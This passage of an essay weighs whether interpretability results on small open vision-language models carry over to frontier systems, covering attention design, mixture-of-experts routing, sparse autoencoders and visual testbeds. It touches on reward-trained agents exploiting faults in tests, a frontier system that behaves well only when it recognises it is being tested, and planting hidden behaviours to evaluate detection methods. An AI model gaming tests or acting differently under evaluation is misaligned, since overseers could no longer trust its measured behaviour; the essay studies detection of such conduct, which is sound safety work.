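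In Chameleon-7B, only the marker that signals the end of the image both drew much of the text's attention and carried information about what the image showed. It received 40 to 50 per cent of the text's attention to the image in layers 2 to 6, and more than 40 per cent of its nearest neighbours showed the right animal. The ordinary image tokens gradually lost this information after layer 10. In LLaVA-OneVision, the ordinary image tokens stayed above 40 per cent on this measure, while the end marker fell below 10 per cent. In Chameleon and Emu3, blocking the text's attention to the end marker harmed captions more than blocking its attention to all the image tokens.

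Findings about where a model keeps visual information may therefore not carry over. In a model like Chameleon, an engineer who followed the LLaVA results and monitored the tokens that cover an object would probably be looking in the wrong place. Overwriting those tokens before they enter the network should still remove the object, because the end marker has to get its information from the image tokens.

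The logit lens might also fail on such a model. It partly works on LLaVA because the visual tokens come to resemble words. In LLaVA-OneVision, the typical cosine similarity between image and text vectors (0 for vectors at right angles, 1 for vectors that point the same way) rose from 0.2 in the early layers to 0.5 in the last. In Chameleon, it never reached 0.1.

The comparison does not isolate early fusion as the cause of the narrow gate, because Chameleon and Emu3 also generate images, which LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral cannot do. Image generation alone does not seem to produce the gate, since Janus and VILA-U generate images without having one. But Serra and colleagues did not test a model that was trained on images from the start but produces only text, and many commercial systems may be of that type. They also propose a fine-tuning method that can remove the gate by spreading the flow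 of information over many image tokens.

### Heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate a weight for each, then takes the weighted average of their values. The model stores these keys and values while it generates its answer, which takes a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values. *Grouped Query Experts* (2026) gives the example of 16 query heads with 8 sets, so that two heads share each set. Multi-query attention uses one set for all heads. According to *PeekKV* (2026), most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen.

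LLaVA-1.5 uses ordinary attention, in which each query head has its own keys and values. Its language model, Vicuna v1.5, derives from Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports grouped-query attention only for the versions with 34 and 70 billion parameters, and LLaVA-1.5 comes in sizes of 7 and 13 billion. Newer small VLMs already share keys and values between heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 query heads share 4 sets (*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, 2025). Altering one key or value therefore affects one head in LLaVA-1.5 but seven in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

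The difference matters most for claims about what a particular head does and for interventions on keys and values, and much less for claims about which tokens hold an object's identity. Even some findings about heads carry over, since removing the heads that copy false prompts also worked in two models with grouped-query attention.

### Layers made of experts

LLaVA's language model is dense, meaning every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Barez and colleagues report that these models have from 8 to more than 256 experts per layer. Open and closed models from the same company can differ in this way. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models of 2024 were dense, while it kept two mixture-of-experts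 versions proprietary.

Expert routing complicates activation patching in particular. Suppose a researcher copies an activation into layer 10, and the model's score for "cat" rises by 3 points. The new activation may have raised the score directly, but it may also have changed which experts run in layer 15. The researcher can repeat the test while making later layers use the same experts as before the patch. If the score now rises by only 1 point, the other 2 depended on the change of experts.

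*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses a design of this sort. It swaps an active expert for an inactive one in up to three chosen layers, and lets later layers select their experts normally unless the experiment fixes their selection. Fixing the selection may give some experts activations that the router would never have sent them, so the 1 point in the example does not quite measure what the activation does in normal use.

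Mixing two runs of a mixture-of-experts model often changes which experts it uses. *RouteVerify* (2026) replaced the router's scores on one example with its scores on another in three such models. This changed the selected experts in 49 of 64 cases in GPT-OSS (an open-weight model from OpenAI), 63 of 64 in Gemma and 61 of 64 in Nano. The paper uses these counts only to confirm that the intervention worked, but they also suggest that two inputs seldom use exactly the same experts. A patching result from a dense model does not show how much of the effect would pass through such switches. Probes are less affected by this problem because they only read activations.

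### Training by reward

Vicuna v1.5 learned to answer questions by imitating example conversations. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, to train agents that carry out long tasks. An agent rewarded for passing a test may learn to exploit a fault in the test. LLaVA-1.5 had no opportunity to learn this because its training did not reward results.

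This difference therefore casts more doubt on findings about goals, deception and the choice of actions than on findings about how a model recognises a cat. Recognition may be affected too, since rewards could change which details of a screen the model extracts. Liu and colleagues came close to testing the effect of reinforcement learning on a VLM when they built versions of LLaVA on Vicuna v1.5 and on Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had also trained with rewards based on human preferences. The two did about equally well on a test in English, but the Llama 2-Chat version did worse on the Chinese translation. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the mostly English data behind Llama 2-Chat, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the rewards. It also measured only the models' answers, and neither version had training on long tasks.

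### Hundreds of screenshots

LLaVA-1.5 normally handles one image at a time, and Liu and colleagues list its inability to understand several images together as a limitation. Llama 2 accepts about 4,096 tokens, so seven images of 576 tokens each would nearly fill its context window. At the same rate, an agent's 200 screenshots would take 115,200 tokens.

An experiment with one photograph cannot show how an agent uses a long history of images. Suppose a warning appears in the third screenshot and is gone by the fortieth. If the agent still takes the warning into account, it may be attending to the old image tokens or relying on a note it wrote at the time. A monitor trained on single images might also treat the old warning as if it were still on the screen. Methods such as *PeekKV* complicate this further by discarding some of the stored keys and values to save memory. Later steps can no longer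 attend to an image token once its keys and values have been discarded.

Findings about where a model stores information and when it uses it are the least likely to carry over to a frontier system. Findings about how the encoder turns an image patch into a vector are more likely to carry over, provided the frontier system processes patches in a similar way.

### Similar representations, different computations

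Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models that represent a problem similarly also work out the answer similarly. They studied text-only language models, so their results apply to VLMs only by analogy. They gave 800 problems on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and common sense to 16 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the activation at every layer for the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

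They compared the models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same set of problems in the same pattern. Let X be a table with one row per problem, containing the first model's activations, and Y the same for the second model. After subtracting the average of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ · ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three problems, and each model's activation is a single number. The first model's activations are 1, 0 and −1, and the second's are 1, 1 and −2. Then YᵀX is 3, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 6, so CKA is 9/12, or 0.75. This is a fairly high score, even though the second model does not distinguish the first two problems at all.

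CKA scores also stay the same when a model's representations are rotated. Two models can have a score of 1 even if the direction that represents a concept in one represents something else in the other. A high score is therefore no reason to expect a probe or steering vector copied unchanged from one model to work in the other.

Usama and Chang then divided each model's layers at a decision point, the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Across all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, average similarity was 0.875 before the decision point and 0.274 after it. The drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the pairs. They infer that findings about how models process input should carry over, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably will not. If the same holds for VLMs, the finding about heads that copy a false number in the first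 layer is more likely to carry over than the finding about later layers, where an object's true colour competes with its usual one.

Usama and Chang also compared untrained models with random weights and found an average similarity of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 average for trained models. The score of 0.875 before the decision point may therefore mostly reflect the models' shared architecture, so it is weak evidence that they learned the same mechanisms.

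The low score has problems too. The paper reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another comparison and does not explain how this fits with 0.274 after the decision point. The last layers also prepare the next word, so part of the divergence may arise because the models begin their answers differently. CKA compares entire activations, so it can be low even if two models share a mechanism, when that mechanism accounts for a small part of the activations. The 14 models in this comparison have at most 14 billion parameters, so the drop does not show how a small model differs from a very large one.

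They also tested whether models share information about whether their answers are correct. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66 per cent accuracy whether another would answer correctly, but always guessing the more common outcome would have achieved 62.9 per cent. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed only 1.5 per cent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5 per cent in a larger test on problems that at least ten models had solved. The shared signal is weak and apparently has little effect on the models' answers.

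In a further experiment, Usama and Chang set the output of one attention head at a time to zero, at three depths in six models, and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. They report that the largest share changed was 43 to 63 per cent for models with ordinary attention and 20 per cent for models with grouped-query attention. They conclude that findings from the first group may not transfer to the second, which would limit the usefulness of work on LLaVA-1.5. But several of their labels for attention type conflict with the developers' descriptions. Google's report *Gemma* (2024), for example, says that the 2-billion-parameter version uses multi-query attention. The table shows the results with both sets of labels.

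| Model | Attention according to Usama and Chang | Attention actually used | Largest effect of one head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | Grouped-query | 63 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Ordinary | Ordinary | 47 |
| Gemma 2B | Ordinary | Multi-query | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | Grouped-query | 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Grouped-query | Grouped-query | 20 |

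With the labels corrected, the share of changed answers ranges from 20 to 63 per cent in the models with grouped-query attention, and the only model with ordinary attention falls within that range. The experiment therefore provides no real evidence that the type of attention matters. It suggests that the importance of single heads varies a lot between models, even among those with the same type of attention. But each model was tested on 30 problems, so 20 per cent is only six changed answers. Usama and Chang also acknowledge that setting a whole head to zero can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the head's normal function.

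### When a search finds nothing

A negative finding on a small model is much less useful than a positive one, which at least gives researchers something to look for in a larger model. Barez and colleagues argue that when researchers train a simplified network to imitate a model's internal computations, the original may contain a mechanism for deception even if the simplified network does not, because two networks can give the same output through different computations. The argument is stronger for a small VLM, which was not trained to imitate the frontier system and cannot do many of the same tasks.

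Suppose a company worries that its frontier system behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and is 20 per cent confident that the system has a mechanism for this. Its researchers search a small VLM and find nothing. If the small model is too weak to recognise a test, they would have found nothing whether or not the frontier system has the mechanism, so the company's confidence should stay at 20 per cent. If they instead searched the frontier system itself, using a method that finds the mechanism 70 per cent of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive, and found nothing, the company's confidence should fall to about 7 per cent.

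Failing to find a mechanism in a small model can be some evidence that a frontier model lacks it too, if there is independent reason to think that either both models would develop it or neither would. This is hard to argue for dangerous behaviour that depends on advanced abilities or long reinforcement learning. Finding the mechanism is more useful, because it shows that a network of that kind can learn it and gives the frontier model's developer a reason to check its own system.

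### Open no longer means old

Defenders of open-model research can accept much of this and reply that it is mostly an argument against LLaVA-1.5, which dates from October 2023. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Much newer open models are therefore available to someone studying LLaVA-1.5 three years after its release, and most of the delay comes from the researcher's choice of model and budget.

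Researchers can also test many of the differences directly on newer open models. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained on images from the start, Qwen2.5-VL uses grouped-query attention, and GPT-OSS has a mixture-of-experts architecture. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the stronger open-weight models, accepts images.

Some researchers have begun causal work on mixture-of-experts multimodal models. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) raises the router's scores for experts it has linked to a particular domain, either moderately or to the highest score in the layer. As a control, it applies the moderate increase to the same number of random experts, to check whether disturbing the router is enough to produce any improvement. But causal studies of how the strongest open models process images seem rare. The vision experiments on LLaVA and its relatives used models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most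 were much smaller.

Limited computing power explains part of this. Usama and Chang ran most of their study on a single consumer graphics card in about 30 hours, but needed two 80-gigabyte A100 processors for the models with 70 billion parameters or more. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters would need about 13 such processors just to hold its weights at one byte each, because all the experts must be available even though each token uses only a few. Barez and colleagues write that methods that trace computations in detail can require too much computing power for frontier models, while less demanding ones such as probes often give only a coarse picture. A university group may therefore have to choose between a detailed study of an old model and a rough one of a recent model.

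The four-month figure also measures what models can do, not how they work inside. A recent open model narrows the design differences that sceptics point to, but its developers cannot reproduce training that another company keeps secret. If a frontier system learned to deceive because of particular rewards, an open model trained without them may contain nothing similar, however well it scores on the same tests.

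## The case for visual tasks as testbeds of interpretability methods

Researchers who favor visual tasks as testbeds think that the errors of interpretability methods, such as probes and SAEs, are easier to catch in pictures than in text. Their argument is about the methods, so it can be right even if no finding about LLaVA applies to a frontier system.

Much of the case for visual testbeds comes from a 2024 online discussion of *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph and Nanda, 2024). The post introduced Prisma, a software library that adapts tools for studying language models to image models, and called extending interpretability beyond language crucial for safety. One commenter found this odd because they thought mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. Another suggested that some insights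 might apply to all kinds of models but be easier to discover in images.

### Small models with exact answers

This commenter argued that an image generator will be much smaller than a language model that is about equally impressive at its own task. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, is far from a toy but tiny by the standards of language models. Its autoencoder, the part that compresses and reconstructs pictures, is smaller still. Researchers who try a method on such a model have fewer parts to explain and a smaller jump in size from a toy network to one that people actually use.

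The commenter had image generators and autoencoders in mind, and most of this advantage disappears in a VLM, where only the encoder is small. A small model is also a less demanding test. A method could completely explain Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without dealing with planning or deception, the things a company would most like to detect in a frontier system.

The stronger argument is that some visual tasks have an ideal output that anyone can work out. An autoencoder, for example, should return the picture it received. If a pixel has a true brightness of 0.52 and an intervention moves the network's output from 0.50 to 0.53, the error has fallen from 0.02 to 0.01, so the intervention helped. Other networks store a three-dimensional scene in their weights, and researchers can compare the output with the original scene at any point.

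Language models usually have no known ideal output. Suppose an intervention raises the probability of "Paris" after "The best city in Europe is" from 0.20 to 0.25. Nobody knows the ideal probability, so researchers can't tell whether the model got better or worse and can only judge whether the change makes sense. The commenter conceded that text autoencoders also have a known ideal output. But image models with this property already exist for practical reasons, so researchers can study them without giving up realism. A VLM falls somewhere in between, because the ideal probabilities for its words are unknown but the image determines whether "blue" is the right answer.

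### Two pictures that differ in one cube

Suppose a researcher uses 3D software to build a scene with a red cube, a green sphere and a grey cylinder on a white table. She renders it, changes the cube to blue, and renders it again with the same camera and lamp. When she subtracts one picture from the other, she finds that they are identical in 534 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image patches. Of the 42 that differ, 30 show the cube and 12 show where it reflects a little coloured light onto the table and the sphere.

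This lets her check exactly how far the colour spreads inside the encoder. If the activations at one of the 534 identical patches differ between the two runs, the difference must have come from other patches through attention, because nothing else about the input changed. With photographs of two different cubes, she could not rule out that the lighting or the camera had also changed.

A researcher can use rendered scenes to check what a feature represents. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a feature that activates strongly on a red cube, which an automatic labeller might name "red cube". The researcher renders a thousand more scenes in which colour, shape, position and lighting vary independently, so that red and round do not go together as they do in photographs of tomatoes. If the feature's average activation is 8 for red cubes, 8 for red spheres and 1 for blue cubes, it represents red things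 in general, and the label was too narrow.

Pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect are harder to make from photographs than from text, where "the cube is red" and "the cube is blue" differ by a single word. In the abstract for his talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, William Rudman attributes the scarcity of mechanistic interpretability research on multimodal models to a lack of effective ways to corrupt images for causal experiments, and he presents a new corruption scheme, NOTICE, as a remedy. Rendered images also let researchers change a scene by degrees. A researcher can turn a cube from red to blue in a hundred steps and see whether the activations change gradually or jump at the point where people would start using a different color word.

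Suppose she copies the activations at the cube's patches from the red run into the blue run at layer 10, and LLaVA answers "red". These activations can evidently determine the answer, but she still doesn't know how the model uses them to produce it. The model might find the cube by its shape and then read off the colour. It might use the object nearest the left edge, or report whichever bright colour covers the most patches. Each of these procedures could give the right answer for both pictures. She can tell them apart with more scenes, for instance by moving the cube to the right, but she can only test the procedures she has thought of.

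The file for a rendered scene specifies a red object's colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue light, but the model might represent it as a hue, a contrast with a white table or a resemblance to strawberries. Rendered scenes can therefore show whether a method finds the right information in the right place, but not whether it explains the computation correctly. To test explanations, a researcher would need a network whose mechanism she already knew, perhaps because she had built it by hand, and such a network is no easier to get for pictures than for text.

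When researchers know exactly what an input contains, they can still find what a model fails to represent. Rudman reports that the vision encoders of multimodal models place geometrically different shapes in the same region of their representation space, and that models had near-zero accuracy at counting the sides of abstract shapes. The right answers are not in doubt, because anyone can count the sides.

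### Concepts without names

The commenter also suspected that language models seem easier to understand than they are because they work in language. A researcher who studies one usually picks a familiar concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and looks for the mechanism behind it. Researchers also tend to count an SAE feature as interpretable if it matches something people already have a word for. But language models may be powerful partly because they have found useful categories that nobody has named, and researchers who expect familiar ones will mistake these for noise or for a failure of their method.

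Pictures contain a lot of structure that people recognise but cannot name, so researchers who work with pictures have to face this problem early. The commenter admitted that a painter or lighting expert might have names for more of it, but doubted that most people's lack of specialist vocabulary was the whole explanation.

Joseph went further, proposing that language may be a special case of a broader range of inputs, much as ordinary algebra is a special case of abstract algebra. Many researchers instead assume that other kinds of input will be an extension of language. People have shaped language to divide the world into parts they can understand, so a researcher who interprets only text works on material that humans have already sorted. Future AI systems might take in data that human words hardly cover, just as bees see ultraviolet light and turtles navigate by magnetic fields.

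The comparison with algebra is stronger than current interpretability methods justify. A theorem of abstract algebra holds for ordinary numbers because mathematicians prove it from rules that those numbers satisfy. No interpretability method has such a proof, so one that works on images still needs a separate test on text. Joseph herself called these ideas intuitions that she had yet to formalise.

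Vision researchers have also found it hard to do without named categories. In their post, Joseph and Nanda demonstrate a version of the logit lens that assigns each patch of a picture to one of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified the centre of a green apple as a bagel and a group of children as "abaya", a kind of robe, which they attribute to the limited list of categories and perhaps to the children's ethnicity. They acknowledge that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and that no standard dictionary for images determines which.

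Pictures may be a good place to learn about unnamed concepts, but researchers can also look for them directly in language models. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjusts the word's vector until it captures a pattern in a set of examples, such as incorrect answers. It then asks the model what the word means. Some of the synonyms the model offers seem odd to people but work as synonyms for the model.

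### Which way the methods have travelled

If images are the better place to develop methods, we would expect methods to spread from vision to language, as circuit analysis did. Circuit analysis explains a behaviour by a small set of a network's parts and the connections between them. Chris Olah and colleagues began it in 2020 on image classifiers and described units that detect things such as floppy ears. Other researchers later applied it to language models.

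Since then, methods have mostly moved from language to vision. Joseph and her collaborators based Prisma on TransformerLens, a library for language models, and the post advises newcomers to learn language interpretability first. Its early results came from techniques developed for language models. Applied to a picture of a cat sitting in a toilet, the logit lens decoded the cat patches to "cat" and the toilet patches to "toilet", although the model had learned only to give one label to a whole picture. With activation patching, Joseph found a single attention head in which replacing the activation at one position changed the classification from tabby cat to Border collie.

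Some ideas from language-model interpretability do not transfer directly to vision. In the image classifiers that Prisma supports, every patch can attend to every other, so it can be unclear which way information flows. Induction heads in language models continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A picture has no "earlier" part, and Joseph and Nanda list whether vision models have an equivalent as an open problem. Joseph also thought that her logit-lens results might be misleading, because different layers may not represent information in the same format, and suggested checking them with a lens trained separately for each layer.

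SAEs have more mixed origins. The idea behind them is that a signal can be rebuilt from a few elements of a large set. For this idea, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) cites a 1997 paper on whether the brain's visual cortex works this way. But the success of SAEs on language models led researchers to try them on modern vision models. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) found that effective SAEs for vision can be much less sparse than those for language, meaning that they use more features at once. Replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes even improved the model's predictions, which is surprising because the reconstruction loses information. Settings chosen because they work best on images might therefore work badly on text.

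This record contains one strong but old precedent for the testbed position. It is only weak evidence against the position, because far more researchers work on language models, and we would expect them to produce more methods even if images were the better testbed.

### Measuring whether a feature stands for one thing

Pach and colleagues offer a newer candidate for export to language. They wanted a number that measures how far a feature is monosemantic, which means that it stands for a single concept. Their score requires a varied set of images and a separate image model, DINOv2, to judge how similar any two of them are. The researchers rescale a feature's strength on the images so that it runs from 0 to 1, and then compute

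MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where aₙ and aₘ are the feature's strengths on images n and m, sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images, and both sums run over all pairs. The score is thus an average similarity in which a pair counts for more if the feature responds strongly to both images.

Take four images: two parrots, a ruler and a blank wall. A feature has strengths of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots, 0.5 on the ruler and 0 on the wall. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. The pair of parrots has a weight of 0.8, and the pairs that include the ruler have weights of 0.5 and 0.4. Pairs with the wall have no weight. The score is

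(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.48

If the feature did not respond to the ruler at all, the score would be 0.9.

The researchers tested whether people agree with the score by showing 71 online workers pairs of image sets and asking which set was more focused on one thing. Each set came from one feature or neuron. The majority agreed with the score on 82.8 per cent of the 1,000 questions. Agreement was only 56.6 per cent when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

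In CLIP, the encoder that LLaVA uses, the best original neuron scored 0.01 in each layer examined. The best feature of an SAE with as many features as the layer had neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many features, the best score was 1.00 in every case. The equal-size comparison is more informative, because the best of a larger number tends to score higher by luck alone. In that comparison, about 90 per cent of the SAE's features scored better than the original neurons. Typical scores improved until the SAE had four times as many features as the layer had neurons, and then got worse.

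A feature can score high without being important. One that responds only to two nearly identical pictures would score close to 1. A low score can also be misleading. A perfect detector of red would respond to fire engines, tomatoes and dresses, and it might score low if DINOv2 does not rate those images as similar. Testing it on the rendered scenes would immediately show that it detects red.

Making the features cleaner also made the SAE's reconstruction less complete. When the researchers allowed only one active feature at a time, the reconstruction captured 31.3 per cent of the variation in the activations. With 50 it captured 74.9 per cent, but the features were less focused. At the researchers' chosen limit of 20, it missed a third of the variation, and nobody knows what that third contained.

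The score meets part of the commenter's challenge because it requires no name for the concept. It relies on the fact that a single picture can activate a feature by itself, whereas a word usually needs a sentence around it. Pach and colleagues leave adapting the score to text for future work. If somebody manages this and the adapted score helps people choose better features in a language model, images will have made that method easier to develop.

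### Using the features to change what LLaVA sees

Pach and colleagues then inserted an SAE between LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder and the rest of the model. They could add a concept to the language model's input, or remove it, by setting one feature to a chosen strength in every visual token. In one test, they gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they strengthened a pencil feature, the poem first took on the attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils.

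They compared this with ordinary difference-of-means steering. For 100 features, they used a language model to judge whether the concept had appeared or disappeared and whether the rest of the answer was intact. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Test | SAE feature | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Adding: the concept appeared | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| Adding: the answer still followed the prompt | 85.8 | 66.2 |
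| Adding: both | 42.4 | 35.8 |
| Removing: the concept disappeared | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Removing: unrelated content remained | 81.4 | 38.7 |
| Removing: both | 52.5 | 33.3 |

The SAE features changed the target concept no more often than ordinary steering did, but they did less damage to everything else. Even so, more than half of the attempts to add a concept and nearly half of the attempts to remove one failed on at least one of these criteria.

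The failures show that the monosemanticity score does not reliably predict what a feature will do. A feature that responded specifically to golden retrievers could make LLaVA write about dogs of any kind, and some features that detected a concept well had no clear effect when the researchers changed them. Pach and colleagues suggest that removing features could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model. In their own example, however, weakening the feature for knives first made LLaVA mistake knives for wooden utensils, and only further weakening made it stop mentioning them. Such a filter could make a model misreport a danger if it were too weak, and would make the model overlook the danger even if it worked as intended.

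### Rare features and a misleading cut-off

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2025) examines how far SAEs can be trusted. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, four models that place images and captions in a shared space. They then retrained the SAEs from different random starts, matched the features of two runs as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the matched pairs.

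The average was 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 features with the highest average strength in each run. Those 512 accounted for 99 per cent of the total feature strength. The most heavily used features also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the proportion of images to captions in the training data.

Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the apparent instability of SAEs comes from rare features, which improves on the general complaint that SAEs find something different each time. The finding is less reassuring for safety, because a feature for a rare danger would probably be among the 3,584, and a company that retrained its SAE could lose the feature it was monitoring.

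They also found that nearly all of the heavily used features activated only for images or only for captions. But the directions of many features hardly distinguished images from captions, so this pattern may not mean that the models keep pictures and text apart. The researchers attribute the mismatch to how an SAE selects features, which is to keep only those with the highest values for each input and set the rest to zero.

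Suppose pictures of buses have values of 0.25 to 0.31 along a direction, and captions about buses have values of 0.27 to 0.33. The direction barely separates them. But if the SAE keeps only values above 0.31, the feature will activate for some captions and no pictures. A researcher who saw only the final activation strengths would conclude that the feature represents buses only in text.

To find connections that this cut-off hides, Papadimitriou and colleagues devised a Bridge Score for pairs of features. For feature i on an image and feature j on its caption, it is

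B(i, j) = average(zᵢ zⱼ) × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the strengths of the two features and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. A pair scores highly if the features tend to activate together on matching images and captions and also point in similar directions. With this score, the researchers found many links between image features and text features with related meanings.

The cut-off effect matters more to the testbed argument than what the score shows about these four models, because it is a fault in a widely used method. Matched images and captions exposed it because researchers knew that each pair described the same thing. The fault can probably arise wherever an SAE processes two groups of inputs with slightly different values, including two groups of texts.

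### Labels that mislead

In a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph warns that the images that activate a neuron most do not necessarily predict what it does. She cites a "politics neuron" that represents Donald Trump at some activation strengths and LGBTQ themes at others. Someone who saw only the top images would miss part of its function, so she recommends sampling images from the whole range of strengths. Pach and colleagues follow this advice in their score, which weights every image by the feature's response, but they used the top images to identify each concept in their steering tests.

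Automatic labelling can introduce other mistakes. Joseph and her collaborators showed GPT-4 pictures of frogs with the leaves highlighted as the part that activated a neuron, but it kept describing the frogs. When they masked the frogs, GPT-4 often lacked the context to recognise what was left.

Some researchers check a feature's label by generating images from it and testing whether the feature responds. In one of Joseph's examples, GPT-4o labelled a feature "image of a ship" based on the images that activated it. The image generator then produced cartoon ships, unlike the original images. If a feature doesn't respond to such drawings, the label may be wrong, or the drawings may fall outside the model's usual inputs. Asking for a photorealistic ship may not solve this problem.

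Rendered cubes have the same weakness. The researcher knows exactly what is in the scene, but a model trained mostly on photographs may process a plain cube on a white table in an unusual way. She would have to repeat the important tests on photographs. Prisma makes this easier by using a segmentation model to outline the objects in ImageNet pictures, though the outlines are only as accurate as that model.

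Even if a feature is labeled correctly, the model may not use it. Joseph gives the example of a feature that responds to pies but may play no part in classifying them. Ablating the feature could test whether it does.

### What would count as helping a frontier model

None of these studies tested its lessons on a frontier system, but it is fairly clear what a successful test would look like. Suppose a company trains an SAE on its frontier system and finds a feature that activates during safety tests and never in ordinary use. Its researchers might conclude that the system recognises when it is being tested. If they know about the cut-off effect, they will first compare the feature's values before the SAE discards those below the cut-off. They may find that the values are almost the same in both settings but exceed the cut-off only in the tests. If this changed the company's decision about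 the system, research on images and captions would have made a practical difference. A sceptic could still reply that someone comparing English and French texts would have found the same fault.

A broader trial would test whether visual tasks help people choose between methods. The company could rank ten methods by how well they locate known objects and colours in rendered scenes, and rank the same ten by their results on small text models. It could then plant 20 hidden behaviours in copies of its frontier system and have a separate team search for them with each method. If the best method on the visual tasks found 16 of the behaviours and the best on the text tasks found 9, that would be good evidence for the visual testbed, especially if the visual ranking also predicted the order of the other methods. If both rankings put the same method first, the text tasks alone would have led the company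 to the same choice.

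## The case that vision work is premature or redundant

A trial that plants hidden behaviours in a frontier system would take a lot of skilled work, and some people doubt that research on images deserves the effort. They may think it premature, because mechanistic interpretability has yet to prove useful even on text, or redundant, because tools built for text will work on images too. Success with text tools would weaken the first objection but strengthen the second.

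### Fusion plants in many countries

In March 2024, Joseph and Nanda argued that interpretability had to keep pace with new multimodal models such as Sora, Gemini and Claude 3, because advanced AI would be multimodal and research on anything other than language lagged behind. One commenter found it odd to call this work crucial, and thought mechanistic interpretability was in roughly the same position as fusion power. Many countries will eventually need fusion plants, the commenter argued, but it would be strange to conclude that research on building them must extend beyond the United States. The main obstacle is showing that the technology works at all, and spreading the research over more countries does little to help with that.

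The remaining disagreement between the commenter and Joseph was about emphasis. The commenter conceded that work on other kinds of input was a reasonable way to diversify research, and that somebody should check whether images pose any extra obstacle. Joseph mostly agreed with the commenter and said the comment might change how she presented the project.

Another reader objected more strongly, arguing that interpretability research aims to explain how models work and does not have to produce tangible results. They gave the example of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which they said researchers had now explained. The first commenter was sceptical. Somebody else said that induction heads seemed to be a big part of the explanation but that they were still confused about it. The reader who had given the example then claimed only that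 researchers have some understanding of in-context learning.

The first commenter also replied to the point about aims, arguing that if the purpose is to detect misalignment in very powerful future systems, researchers should be able to solve a roughly similar problem now, and better than existing methods do, at least in a test bed. This seems a fair demand of anyone who justifies vision work by its benefits for safety, though it doesn't apply to someone who studies image models out of curiosity.

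The comparison with fusion is weaker. Fusion plants in France and Ohio would rely on the same physics, whereas Joseph and Nanda describe interpreting vision models as like interpreting language models, but "in a fun-house mirror". However, they write that many language techniques carry over because both kinds of model are transformers. This is closer to the commenter's view than to their own claim that the work is urgent.

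Researchers who think that methods are easier to develop on images have a reason to start before any method works on text. Their research may be more like work on a second fusion reactor design. Physicists work on both tokamaks and stellarators, although neither yet powers a grid, because nobody knows which will succeed first.

### What the redundancy argument assumes

The commenter also asked why a method would solve the problem for language and then fail on images. That question belongs to the redundancy objection, which has three premises:

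1. A VLM converts the content of an image into the same representations that it uses for text.
2. A tool that works on those representations works whether text or an image produced them.
3. The dangers worth looking for pass through those representations.

If all three hold, a company with good text tools needs little else for images.

The first premise is the empirical one. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tests it by training only a linear adapter between a frozen image network and a frozen language model, so that learning about images cannot alter the language model. The second premise is nearly true by definition, since a probe gives identical activations identical scores. The third is mostly a judgement about which risks matter.

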